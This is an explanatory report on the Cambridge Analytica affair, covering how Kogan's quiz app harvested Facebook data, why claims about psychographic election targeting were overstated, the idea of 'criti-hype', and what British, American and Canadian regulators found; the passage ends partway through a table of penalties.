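# Overstated claims about psychographic election targeting and what they teach about the credibility of AI risk warnings

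## The company, the data and the basic terms

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm, best known for its work on American campaigns between 2014 and 2016. It offered to estimate each voter's personality from personal data and help campaigns tailor their messages to it. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the firm had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, almost none of whom had ever dealt with it. Many people came to believe that it had swung Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union (Brexit) and Donald Trump's election that year. Regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada later confirmed serious misuse of personal data. Investigators also found that the firm's methods were mostly ordinary, and they found no proof that these methods were unusually persuasive.

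### The people and the companies

Cambridge Analytica grew out of Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL), a British company that Nigel Oakes started in the early 1990s and that did political, government and military work in many countries. In December 2013 the SCL group set up Cambridge Analytica in Delaware, with money from the hedge-fund billionaire Robert Mercer, to sell its services to American campaigns. Alexander Nix ran the group's elections business, SCL Elections, and was also chief executive of the new firm. Its board included Mercer's daughter Rebekah and Steve Bannon, who became chief executive of Trump's campaign in August 2016. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating in 2017. In its closing letter of October 2020, the ICO described Cambridge Analytica as the brand under which the SCL companies mostly traded, and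 treated the two as one operation, SCL/CA.

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, then a researcher and lecturer at the University of Cambridge. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he described himself as a social psychologist who works on well-being, kindness and compassion. In May 2014 he founded a company, Global Science Research (GSR), to do the SCL/CA job outside his university post.

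Christopher Wylie, a Canadian data specialist, joined SCL in 2013, helped found Cambridge Analytica and left in 2014. Wylie says he resigned out of growing unease, while the firm says he left to start a competitor. His own company, Eunoia Technologies, also received some of Kogan's data. He became the whistleblower behind the 2018 newspaper reports.

AggregateIQ (AIQ), a firm in Victoria, British Columbia, built campaign software for SCL/CA and placed online advertisements for its clients. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019), AIQ also worked for four campaigns on the Leave side of the Brexit referendum: Vote Leave, BeLeave, Veterans for Britain and the Democratic Unionist Party. This shared contractor probably helps explain why the Brexit and Trump stories merged, although the ICO concluded that Kogan's data covered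 American voters and could not have been used in the referendum.

The *First General Counsel's Report*, by lawyers at the Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, describes the firm's clients. It contains allegations and recommendations rather than final findings. In 2014 SCL/CA worked for a super PAC (a committee that may raise unlimited money but must spend it independently of candidates) belonging to John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. It also worked for North Carolina's Republican Party, for Thom Tillis, who won a Senate seat in the state that year, and for Art Robinson, a candidate for Congress in Oregon. In the 2016 cycle it worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, then Trump's, and for Make America Number 1, a super PAC that backed Cruz and then Trump. Nobody seriously disputes that these clients hired the firm, only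 how much it decided for them. Tillis's campaign reportedly paid $30,000, while the Campaign Legal Center (2020), a campaign finance watchdog, put the Trump campaign's payments at $5.9 million.

### How a quiz reached people who never took it

Researchers at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre had found that they could predict a person's personality from the public pages that person "likes" on Facebook. SCL/CA wanted to do the same for American voters, and Kogan was an attractive partner largely because of timing. Facebook had been letting outside apps read data about a user's friends as well as the user. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this access, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had an app, registered for his university laboratory. In May 2014 he asked Facebook to extend his access beyond that year. Facebook refused, but let the app keep running until the year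 ended.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, gave the fullest account of what happened next, in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019):

1. SCL/CA paid for participants. Over the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves and gave each a few dollars for completing a survey and granting access to their Facebook data. SCL/CA covered all the costs of the project, more than $500,000, and added questions of its own, including several on national security.
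2. The survey asked each participant to let the app into their Facebook account. Half refused at first. Kogan and SCL/CA then added an assurance that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information". In fact it took the user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads straight to the person's profile.
3. From those who agreed, the app copied gender, birth date, city, page likes and list of friends. It then copied the name, ID, gender, birth date, city and likes of the friends, unless their privacy settings prevented it. The friends saw no request.
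4. Kogan now had survey answers and likes for the same people, and used them to train a statistical model that predicted personality from likes alone. He ran this model on the friends, who had answered nothing. As a rule he wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.
5. GSR matched the profiles to voter records that SCL/CA supplied, and sent the matched records back with personality scores attached. The first contract covered 11 states, and an agreement of January 2015 added the other 39.

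Facebook objected strongly to the word "breach". Grewal (2018), a senior Facebook lawyer, insisted in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that nobody had hacked a system or stolen a password and that "everyone involved gave their consent". He was right about the hacking. His claim about consent is much harder to defend, because the participants consented in reliance on a false assurance and their friends had merely left a privacy setting unchanged.

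The published totals measure different things. The ICO put the app's users at about 300,000 worldwide, and the FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 in the United States. The first press reports in March 2018 put the number of people affected at 50 million, as DW (2018) recounted in *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches*. In April, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), raised the figure in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* to "up to 87 million people", most of them American, whose information "may have been" improperly shared. That is about 290 people for every person who took the quiz. The 87 million figure is an upper estimate of the people whose data the app collected, and SCL/CA received a narrower set. The ICO traced data on about 2.1 million American voters in the autumn of 2014, which eventually grew to about 30 million, and some of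 this was the output of Kogan's model rather than raw Facebook data.

Kogan gave the same figure of 30 million profiles, but he told American senators that everyone had the app's name wrong, BNN Bloomberg reported in *Cambridge Researcher Kogan Disputes Facebook's Data Leak Story*. He said the data came from an earlier "GSR App", and that "thisisyourdigitallife", the name most accounts use, was a later version with a few hundred users. The FTC used both names for one app.

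AIQ did much of the work of getting advertisements to the people who had been given personality scores. It loaded the scores, along with voter and consumer data, into a program called Ripon, which campaign staff could use to plan door-to-door routes or list voters with chosen characteristics. AIQ then uploaded names and email addresses from such lists to Facebook, which found the matching accounts (a "custom audience") and showed them the advertisement. Facebook could also look for other users who resembled the people on the list (a "lookalike audience"). Both were standard tools that any advertiser could use at the time.

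### From the contract to the closing letter

- 4 June 2014: GSR and SCL Elections sign their contract. The app collects data over the summer, and the US midterm elections follow in November.
- May 2015: GSR hands over the last of the data. The two sides fail to agree on further projects and stop working together.
- December 2015: News reports describe Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Facebook demands that Kogan and SCL/CA delete it.
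- 2016: Britain votes to leave the European Union on 23 June. Trump wins the presidency on 8 November.
- April 2017: Nix signs a certificate for Facebook stating that SCL has destroyed the data.
- 16 and 17 March 2018: Facebook suspends SCL/CA, Kogan and Wylie, after hearing that some of the data survives. The next day *The New York Times* and *The Observer* publish their investigations.
- May 2018: SCL/CA shuts down and Cambridge Analytica files for bankruptcy.
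- December 2019: The FTC rules that Cambridge Analytica deceived Facebook users. The company offers no defence. Nix and Kogan have already agreed to settle.
- 2 October 2020: The ICO sends its closing letter to Parliament.

The press reported in December 2015 that the firm was using Facebook data, but the public took little notice until March 2018. Morris (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be*, suggested that people had heard warnings about mass data gathering for at least a decade and grew angry only when the data seemed to have decided an election. If so, the privacy story became famous in large part because people believed the data had affected the result.

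### Personality, targeting and measurement

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (self-discipline and order), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). The initials spell OCEAN, which is what SCL/CA's scores were called. Each trait is a scale, so a person has five scores rather than a single type.

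Psychographic targeting means choosing or wording messages for people according to their estimated personality traits. Microtargeting is the broader practice of sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on any kind of personal data, such as age, address, party registration or magazine subscriptions.

Suppose a candidate for mayor, Okafor, wants to build a flood barrier. Her campaign uses property records to find homeowners on low-lying streets and sends them this message: "The barrier will protect 400 homes by the river. Vote Okafor on 3 May." This is microtargeting, because the campaign knows where these people live and guesses what they care about, but knows nothing about their personalities. Now suppose the campaign also buys personality scores and sends a different message to the homeowners on those streets who score high on neuroticism: "The next flood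 could come at night, while your children are asleep. Vote Okafor on 3 May." The second message is psychographic because the campaign changed the wording to suit an estimated personality trait.

SCL/CA's real work included advertisements of this sort. For Bolton's super PAC, it advised on six short films in very different styles. One was for voters whom its model rated conscientious and agreeable. It had cheerful music and showed Bolton outdoors on a bright day, talking about leaving "a stronger, safer America for our children".

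If the first Okafor advertisement wins votes, that is not because of the personality scores. To find out whether the scores add anything, a researcher has to compare the two versions directly, and the reliable way to do that is a randomised experiment. The researcher randomly assigns people to see one version, the other or neither, and then compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance and by what they saw.

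Researchers usually give the result in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. Suppose 5,000 people see an advertisement and 5,000 do not, and afterwards 51% of the first group and 50% of the second support the candidate. The effect is 1 pp. A different 10,000 people would have produced a slightly different number, so researchers add a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 experiments like this one. Here it runs from roughly −1 to +3 pp, so researchers cannot tell whether the advertisement was useful or useless. They would need about 160,000 people to narrow the range to 0.5 pp on either side of the estimate. Effects this small are still worth measuring, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than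 1 pp each.

### Five claims in one story

The story that spread in 2018 combined five claims: that SCL/CA misused data, that the data revealed people's personalities, that messages matched to personality persuade more, that campaigns used such messages, and that the messages changed election results. Each claim needs its own evidence. A firm can take data it has no right to and learn little from them. It can estimate personality fairly well and still write advertisements that persuade nobody, or sell a working method to a campaign that never uses it. The plentiful good evidence that SCL/CA misused data therefore shows almost nothing about whether the messages changed election results.

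Some people recognized early that the claims were overstated. Within about a week of the first reports, Morris wrote that Facebook's abuse of its users' trust was real, but that Cambridge Analytica was "hardly the master manipulator" it had claimed to be. He also thought the firm's weakness was no reason to worry less about digital profiling in general. Kogan, who had an obvious interest in the matter, told Parliament in April 2018 that some of the allegations were true and many others were exaggeration or worse.

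A company with a personality model probably did not decide two national votes, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing bad happened. The questions are which of the five claims were mistaken, how they came to be so widely believed, and what that should mean for people who give or hear later warnings about technology, including artificial intelligence.

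## What was claimed about the company's power, and by whom

Most of the strong claims about SCL/CA's power came from people who sold its services or had helped build them. Journalists, film-makers and some academics then repeated these claims as warnings. Others doubted them early on, and several of the best objections appeared in print a year before the March 2018 scandal.

### What would have counted as evidence

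Each of the five claims needs its own evidence, but people often supported one with evidence for another, or with facts that had little bearing on any of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | What people usually offered |
|---|---|---|
| The firm misused data | Contracts, app records, testimony about consent | The same, and it was good evidence |
| The data revealed personality | A comparison of the firm's scores with people's own questionnaire answers | Academic studies of other data |
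| Matched messages persuade more | An experiment comparing matched and unmatched versions | Slides from sales talks |
| Campaigns used matched messages | The advertisements, and lists of who received them | Proof that campaigns had paid the firm |
| The messages changed results | An estimate of votes moved, set against the winning margin | The fact that the client won |

Payments to the firm are weak evidence that its product worked, because the Mercer family financed both the firm and the politicians who hired it. Business Insider reported that for candidates like Cruz and Trump, the firm mainly served as a route to the family's power and donations. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University who had written a book on campaign databases, argued in testimony to the US Senate that too much else was happening in those campaigns for Trump's win or Cruz's rise in Iowa to count as evidence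 either (*Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*, 2018). If they did count, the defeats of Cruz and of Ben Carson, another client, would prove the method useless.

### The sales talk

By November 2015, Alexander Nix was telling reporters that he had scored the personality of every voter in the United States. When one of them, Liz Goodwin, asked whether he could already predict hers, he said, "Oh, yes." Miller (2015) reposted the exchange on his Illinois politics blog in *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States*.

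Nix gave a fuller version on 19 September 2016 at the Concordia Summit, a conference of politicians and executives in New York. He said a survey of hundreds of thousands of Americans had allowed the firm to "predict the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". According to Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election*, he also said the firm held 4,000 to 5,000 data points on each adult. The ICO later checked this claim and thought it exaggerated.

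In *Cambridge Analytica exposed*, Grassegger (2016) described the slides. Gun-rights voters who scored high on neuroticism and conscientiousness would see an intruder's hand smashing a window, while agreeable ones who scored low on openness would see a man and a child out shooting at sunset. Nix then filtered a map of Iowa down to one persuadable man, with his address and personality. Kroll (2018), in *Cloak and Data*, found that this man lived a thousand miles away in North Carolina.

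The firm's brochures were not much more reliable. They offered Cruz's campaign a "revolutionary" program called Ripon as "the future of campaigning". Cruz's research director, Chris Wilson, asked about it daily for months. Former staff told Kroll that in August 2015 one of the firm's consultants admitted to Wilson that Ripon "doesn't exist" and said he had just resigned because he could not go on lying. AIQ did build software with that name, so the remark was probably too strong. The campaign thought it was buying a working product, but it was paying millions to have one developed.

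Nix wanted clients, and Trump's victory was excellent advertising. The same day, he put out a press release praising "our revolutionary approach to data-driven communication". He soon told Grassegger of inquiries from Switzerland, Germany and Australia.

When the publicity turned hostile, the firm played down its use of psychographics. After Grassegger's article appeared in German, a spokesperson replied that "Psychographics was hardly used at all". The firm told BuzzFeed News, in *The Truth About The Trump Data Team*, that it had lacked the time, while its website still carried articles about the technique's role in the campaign. In early 2018, Nix boasted again, this time to an undercover reporter from Britain's Channel 4 who was posing as a client. "We did all the research, all the data, all the analytics," he said, in a recording quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio. In June he told a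 parliamentary hearing that he felt "victimised". Richterich (2018), in *How Data-driven Research Fuelled the Cambridge Analytica Controversy*, observed that the firm's people presented themselves as powerful or as victims depending on who was listening.

Both stories suited the firm when it told them, so neither deserves much weight alone. For Trump's campaign, the denial has better support. emptywheel's *Trump's Campaign Didn't Use Cambridge Analytica's Pyschographics* (2017) noted repeated denials by Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, and by Matt Oczkowski, who ran SCL/CA's product team. Parscale had reasons to want the credit for himself, but Oczkowski was contradicting his employer's sales pitch. Kroll reported, however, that Cruz's campaign did use the firm's psychological data in Iowa.

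### How the pitch became a warning

Grassegger wrote his investigation with Mikael Krogerus for the Swiss weekly *Das Magazin* in December 2016. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published it in English in January 2017 as *The Data That Turned the World Upside Down*, and readers shared it more than 350,000 times. The two reporters said that SCL/CA would give no proof of its effectiveness and that the question might never be settled. They then listed "clues": Cruz's surprising rise, more rural voters, fewer early votes from African Americans and Trump's low spending. All of these have other explanations. Trump's low spending, for example, fits just as well with the enormous press coverage that Hersh (2018) described in written answers to the senators.

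They also reported that Trump's team tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements on the day of the third presidential debate, but that most differed only in details such as colour or caption. An advertiser can find out which colour gets more clicks without knowing anything about people's personalities. Gary Coby, who ran Trump's digital advertising, called Nix's account a "100% Lie".

Some later writers were less careful. In 2017 Berit Anderson and Brett Horvath published *The Rise of the Weaponized AI Propaganda Machine* in the online magazine *Scout*. As the blog Progress Pond remarked, the real novelty was the use of personality scores. *Psychographics*, from the Swiss business school IMD, stated as fact that the firm had given Trump's campaign "an entirely new weapon for the election machine". In Britain, Carole Cadwalladr of *The Observer* wrote an article headlined "The great British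 Brexit robbery: how our democracy was hijacked".

Journalists gain readers from such stories. Hersh told the Senate that people would rather read about a technology's promise than its limits, and that after every election they want to know why the winner won. *The Washington Post* reported in 2008 that campaigns "can figure out what John Smith at 286 Main Street is thinking". Hersh had studied the databases campaigns used in those years and found that their most useful facts came from public records, such as party registration.

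Christopher Wylie made the most memorable claims. He told *The Observer* that the firm had built models to "target their inner demons", referring to Facebook users. Wylie (2018) said in *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Bannon had wanted "an arsenal of informational weapons". Because he spoke out, Facebook's lawyers sent him threatening letters and the company banned him. But whistleblowers also get more attention when the danger they describe is greater, and Wylie had helped to build what he was describing. He was a valuable witness on how the firm obtained its data, but a much weaker one on the 2016 election, because he had left in late 2014 and, by his own account, had never worked directly on its American campaigns.

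Wylie answered people who doubted profiling by citing peer-reviewed papers and a Facebook patent application on inferring personality, none of which showed how SCL/CA's messages affected voters. Hersh pointed out that Wylie, as a former research director, was the person most likely to have validation studies or experimental results, but had offered none. When a British parliamentary committee asked for evidence that the firm had affected the Brexit result, Wylie compared the case to Olympic doping, where a cheat loses the medal whether or not the drug helped. That is a reasonable argument about punishment, but it is not evidence that the firm affected the result.

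Brittany Kaiser had a similar role in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack*. She said the firm bombarded persuadable people with material "until they saw the world the way we wanted them to". Kaiser had been the firm's business development director, so her job had been to sell this idea. The film-makers had a far better story if she was right, and in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, Clarke (2020) saw no sign that they had checked whether she was. Clarke quoted a reviewer in *The Economist* who thought that if the firm had survived, "its bosses would be using the movie as a testimonial".

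Academics also contributed to these claims. Michal Kosinski, who had done much of the Cambridge research on predicting traits from Facebook likes, had been adding warnings to his papers before the firm was well known. He wrote that his approach "could pose a threat to an individual's well-being, freedom, or even life". After Trump won, he told Grassegger, "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists." The remark cleared him of blame but also likened his discovery to a bomb. In an April article for Stanford's business school, Andrews (2018) announced that the researchers who had warned of abuse "show how psychological profiling gets results". The results came from trials of psychologically matched advertisements for consumer products. Kosinski's warnings were probably sincere, but Richterich argued that the link with real scientists also made the firm's own claims easier to believe.

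### The sceptics of 2017 and 2018

In February 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil was already telling readers, "Don't believe the hype". She wrote in *The Trump 'secret sauce' turned out to be just ketchup* (2017) that the supposed innovation had been around for ages. David Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, wrote in the same month that SCL/CA was "the Theranos of political data", a reference to the company that raised a fortune on a blood test that did not work. He did not dispute the Big Five personality model. He thought targeting by personality was "conceptually quite simple and practically very complicated", and saw no evidence that the firm had solved the practical problems.

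One practical problem with personality targeting is that someone has to write the messages. Grassegger reported that SCL/CA sorted Americans into 32 personality types, the number you get by splitting each of five traits into high and low. A campaign that wanted a separate message for every type on five issues would need 160 of them. Staff would have to write and produce each one, then test whether it worked better than a plain version, and a single test can require tens of thousands of people. Until the summer of 2016, Trump's digital campaign consisted of "more or less one person", Parscale, and SCL/CA sent about a dozen more. A source close to the operation told New Hampshire Public Radio's reporter that they worked on more basic things: online fundraising, undecided voters and turnout.

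Reporters who talked to insiders heard much the same. BuzzFeed News interviewed 13 former employees, campaign staff and rival consultants. One former campaign staffer said the firm "would get very hesitant" whenever the campaign wanted to test the psychographics. In a story excerpted by The Democratic Strategist, Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim of *The New York Times* found a dozen Republican consultants and former Trump aides who thought the firm's abilities were exaggerated. These people had interests too, since consultants on a winning campaign compete for credit. All of BuzzFeed's sources also insisted on anonymity. Still, their accounts agreed with one another and with what the firm said under pressure.

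Hersh's main objection was that the method depends on two guesses in a row, first from likes to personality and then from personality to politics. Boing Boing (2018) had carried a similar description, "two noisy predictors chained together". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the firm's score has a correlation of 0.4 with a voter's real neuroticism (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one), and neuroticism has a correlation of 0.2 with the response to a gun advertisement. If the score is related to the response only through neuroticism, the correlation between the score and the response is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The score then accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how voters respond.

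Wrong guesses can also lose votes. Hersh had studied campaign models that predicted which voters were black or Hispanic, and they were wrong 25 to 30% of the time. He expected personality to be harder to predict. In experiments with Brian Schaffner, he found that voters penalise a candidate whose message was clearly meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains from the people it suited. Hersh said his scepticism came "with a high degree of uncertainty", because Facebook held most of the data that could settle the question.

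*Nature* also examined the evidence for psychographic targeting in a news report, *The scant science behind Cambridge Analytica's controversial marketing techniques* (Gibney, 2018). Boing Boing's *On the junk science and excellent PR of Cambridge Analytica* (2018) concluded that the extra benefit over ordinary targeting was "pretty modest, even according to its biggest proponents". It also addressed the best remaining argument for the fifth claim, that Trump's margin was so thin that even a tiny effect could have tipped it. This is true, but it is equally true of everything else that moved a few votes. It would make SCL/CA one of a great many deciding causes, which is a much weaker claim than that the company hijacked a democracy.

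In MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* (2019), Karpf also asked why gyms were not using psychographics, which should have been enormously valuable to them if they worked as advertised. A gym can count its new members every week, while a presidential campaign gets one result every four years. He also noted that many of the academics who gave the loudest warnings were marketing professors, more used to studying shoppers than voters.

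### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" and discussed it in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its seller's claims about its power. Both the seller and the critic tell the public that the product works, even though one calls it amazing and the other terrifying. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connected the idea with "mind-control ray", the writer Cory Doctorow's phrase for what Facebook's owner, Meta, keeps promising its investors. A critic who warns that Meta really has such a ray helps it sell advertising.

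Nix's lecture gave Grassegger and Krogerus much of their account of how SCL/CA's method worked. Their article was read around the world, and by 2018 legislators were hearing similar claims from a former employee. Nobody who repeated the claims added a measurement of how many voters had changed their minds. A reader who met the claims in a magazine, a film and a Senate transcript might have counted three sources, although much of the material in all three came from the firm's present or former staff.

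In *Cambridge Analytica, Trump, and the new old fear of manipulating the masses* (Nieman Lab, May 2017), the historian Heidi Tworek wrote that the firm had "successfully marketed itself into focus". She compared the affair to the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, after which newspapers described a mass panic that had barely happened. Radio was a new competitor, so the papers had a commercial reason to make it look dangerous.

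Motherboard eventually criticized itself. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* described criti-hype as something "we're often fond of here at Motherboard" when introducing a conversation with Vinsel about the fear that AI will destroy humanity.

### What the reporters got right

The journalists did more than give the firm free publicity. Facebook learned of the data harvesting in 2015 but, according to Wylie, did not warn the affected users until three weeks after the newspapers published in March 2018. Until then no regulator had punished anyone for it. The psychologist Tom Stafford told *The Psychologist* that "UK psychology was mostly silent" when the news first broke in 2015. According to *Pseudo-public political speech*, a committee of the British Parliament was investigating fake news until *The Observer*'s stories turned its attention to SCL/CA.

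This is a good defence of the reporting on data but a poor one of the claims about mind control, because reporters could expose the misuse without endorsing the sales pitch. Within a week of the first stories, *Cambridge Analytica's Facebook Data Abuse Shouldn't Get Credit for Trump* (Chen and Potenza, 2018) described "a shady firm that misused data and lied about it" and added that its methods might not even work.

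The firm's boasts are also fair evidence of what it was willing to do. Channel 4 filmed Nix and his colleagues describing how they could bribe a politician or send women to entrap a candidate. The recording shows what they would offer a stranger for money, though it doesn't prove they ever did either. A firm that buys personality data and promises to play on voters' fears is trying to manipulate them, even if it fails. Karpf wrote of Russian propaganda that "strategic intent is not strategic impact", and the same distinction applies here.

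Emma Briant, an academic who gave evidence to Parliament on the SCL companies, wrote in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant* that the group's pseudo-academic style was "a facade that obscured dirty tactics". Wylie alleged that in one foreign election the group made videos of people being burned alive and mutilated, to frighten voters away from the polls. Clarke counted at least 68 countries where the firm had worked, and noted that its activities outside Britain and the United States received far less coverage than its supposed effect on Trump and Brexit.

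## What regulators found in the company's files

In March 2018 the ICO raided SCL/CA's London offices and seized its computers, which were a better guide to the firm's methods than anything its staff had said in public. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, reported her office's findings in a letter to Parliament dated 2 October 2020. The letter is probably the closest inspection of the firm that any outsider has published. Both the firm's critics and the sceptics have drawn conclusions from it that go beyond what Denham wrote.

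### What the investigators had to work with

The ICO reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, as well as paper records and cloud storage. The evidence had gaps because several devices were damaged or encrypted, the firm had kept poor records of what it did with data, and several senior figures refused interviews.

The investigators worked backwards from this material to trace how the firm had gathered, combined and used personal data, which Denham called a "reverse engineering exercise". They checked the results against contracts, emails and witness statements. They wanted to know whether someone else could repeat the method, and what risk that would pose to the people in the files. They did not test whether the firm's advertisements changed anyone's mind, which is not a data protection regulator's job, so the letter does not show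 whether the advertisements worked.

The investigators did find plenty of bad practice. Kogan's data, or data that looked like his, had ended up in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with "little thought for effective security measures". Some of the American voter records resembled files that had leaked in known breaches. In April 2017, around the time Nix certified to Facebook that the data was gone, employees were running scripts to delete more of it, including a database named "kogan_import". Staff were later confused about how well the deletion had worked. The company also planned to move its data abroad to avoid the ICO, but it stopped trading before it could.

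### Free software and uncertain scores

Nix had called the firm's approach revolutionary. The ICO found that most of its data science ran on free software libraries such as "scikit", a standard toolkit for prediction. Staff tried several ready-made kinds of model on a dataset and kept whichever predicted best. Denham regarded this as normal practice among data scientists and saw no proprietary technology in it. This contradicts the claim that the firm had a secret weapon, but it does not show that its models were bad, since many good predictions are made with the same free tools.

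Denham was more doubtful about the models' accuracy. They had some success with the people whose data was used to build them, but she thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". This common problem is called overfitting. Suppose twelve people who took the quiz like the same bakery's page and, by chance, eleven of them are anxious. A model built on their data would predict that anyone who likes the bakery is anxious, which is right for eleven of the twelve but useless for the bakery's other fans. Data scientists guard against this by testing the finished model on people whose data wasn't used to build it.

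Almost all the voters SCL/CA profiled were new people. At most 270,000 Americans had used the app, while the firm received data on about 30 million voters, so fewer than one in a hundred of them had answered any questions. However, Denham published no accuracy figure, and her remark, which she qualified with "likely", was her office's judgement.

Investigators also found "a degree of scepticism" in employees' internal messages about whether the processing was accurate or reliable, and concern that the leadership's public statements did not match the work. These messages deserve more weight than the denials the firm gave reporters when its publicity turned negative, because the employees were writing to colleagues. But Denham did not quote the messages or say how many employees shared the doubts. Clarke's otherwise careful, sceptical account went further than Denham had, saying the ICO had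 found the firm unable to predict personality accurately.

### Counting the data points

The firm claimed in its marketing material to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which would total over 1.15 trillion. Denham listed some of the datasets that the firm appeared to hold in September 2015, and for five of them gave both the number of people and the approximate number of data points per person.

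| Dataset | People | Points per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer data from DataTrust, the Republican Party's voter data supplier | 100 million | 3,000 | 300 billion |
| Consumer data from the brokers Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | 500 | 80 billion |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 | 17.1 billion |
| Voter files | 160 million | 50 | 8 billion |
| Personality scores | 30 million | 10 | 0.3 billion |
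| Total | | | 405.4 billion |

The five datasets held an average of about 1,760 data points for each of the 230 million adults, about 35% of what the firm advertised. Even someone who appeared in all five would have had only 4,130.

The total is rough because the ICO had no complete list of the datasets, so the firm may have held more, and because some listed items, such as a set of 80,000 survey responses, have no point count. Denham also cited an estimate of "over 130 billion" commercially purchased data points, which is hard to reconcile with the 380 billion in the first two rows. She concluded only that the boast "may have been an exaggeration", which the total supports.

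The personality scores that made the company famous were less than a thousandth of the listed data. About 96% was consumer records and voter files, the kind of data any well-funded American campaign could buy. A small dataset can still matter more than a large one if it predicts something the large one doesn't. But a voter who heard "5,000 data points" and pictured 5,000 facts about her psychology was badly misled. Her file was more likely to be full of things like magazine subscriptions and car ownership.

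### Where the trail stopped

SCL/CA merged Kogan's data into its larger database and ran further models to score everyone in it on predicted party loyalty and other criteria. Some of the scores drew on likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". Analysts used the scores to find clusters of similar people who might receive the same advertisement. Denham thought the whole exercise was probably intended for advertising, but her investigators could not determine whether any particular part of Kogan's data was used in any specific part of a campaign.

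She said only that some of the data had, "it is suspected", played a part in the 2016 presidential election. The Associated Press reported that the company denied using the data for Trump, but that some former employees disputed the denial.

The Canadian regulators learned more about earlier American campaigns because they could question AIQ's principals under oath and search its devices. AIQ told them it had never received raw Facebook data from Kogan. But the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the commissioner for British Columbia found that AIQ knew it was using voters' personality scores. In some cases, sensitive information such as ethnicity or these personality profiles helped determine who was on the list for an advertisement. So SCL/CA used personality scores to choose audiences for some political advertising between 2014 and 2016, but the commissioners did not investigate whether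 those audiences reacted any differently.

Denham found no evidence to change her earlier view that SCL/CA was "not involved in the EU referendum campaign", apart from some early enquiries about data belonging to the UK Independence Party (UKIP). In an annex to the letter, however, she wrote that the firm appeared to have done "a limited amount of work" for Leave.EU, an unofficial pro-Brexit group, by analysing UKIP's membership data. She also found signs that SCL and GSR had meant to profile British voters in 2014 as they had profiled Americans, but none that they went ahead.

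Kogan's app did collect data on at least a million British Facebook users, so suspicion persisted. *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the result of 18 months' work by the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, reported that Facebook had found data matching Kogan's in the audience files AIQ used for the Leave campaigns. Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief, attributed the match to "effectively random chance". He may well have been right, since a long list of British Facebook users would probably include some of that million by accident. The committee left the question open, and Denham later concluded that Kogan had given SCL/CA only American data.

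### How a narrow finding became an acquittal

The letter reached the public mainly as a story about Brexit. The headline of City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* was close to what Denham wrote, but the newspaper wrongly reported in the article that Cambridge Analytica "had not acted illegally".

The error probably comes from a passage where Denham said she had found "no significant breaches" of data protection and marketing law that called for formal action. She was describing a separate strand of her work, on organisations that had campaigned on either side of the referendum, which did not include SCL/CA. Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation* covered the same letter and correctly applied the passage to those organisations. The passage did not clear them of all wrongdoing, because a few paragraphs later Denham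 listed fines that Vote Leave and Leave.EU had already paid.

In November 2018, Denham's office said it had found "serious breaches of data protection principles" at SCL/CA and would have imposed a substantial fine if the company had not gone into administration, the British form of insolvency. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, repeated five days after the letter that she would have looked to act against the firm's "poor data practices" if it had kept trading.

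Critics of the firm also overstated the letter's findings. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP who had sat on the Commons committee, complained of extensive misreporting. But in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) also wrote that the ICO had "finally confirmed" the use of the Facebook data to support Trump's election. Denham had described that use only as suspected.

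### The penalties

Governments and regulators in three countries acted against the companies and people involved.

| Who acted | Against whom | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Facebook | £500,000 fine | Letting apps take people's data without informed consent, and failing to keep it safe |
| ICO | SCL Elections | Criminal conviction, £15,000 fine | Ignoring an order to answer a request for personal data |
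| ICO | Vote Leave, Leave.EU and Emma's Diary, a parenting service | Fines of £40,000, £15,000 and £140,000 | Breaches found in the wider inquiry into political data |
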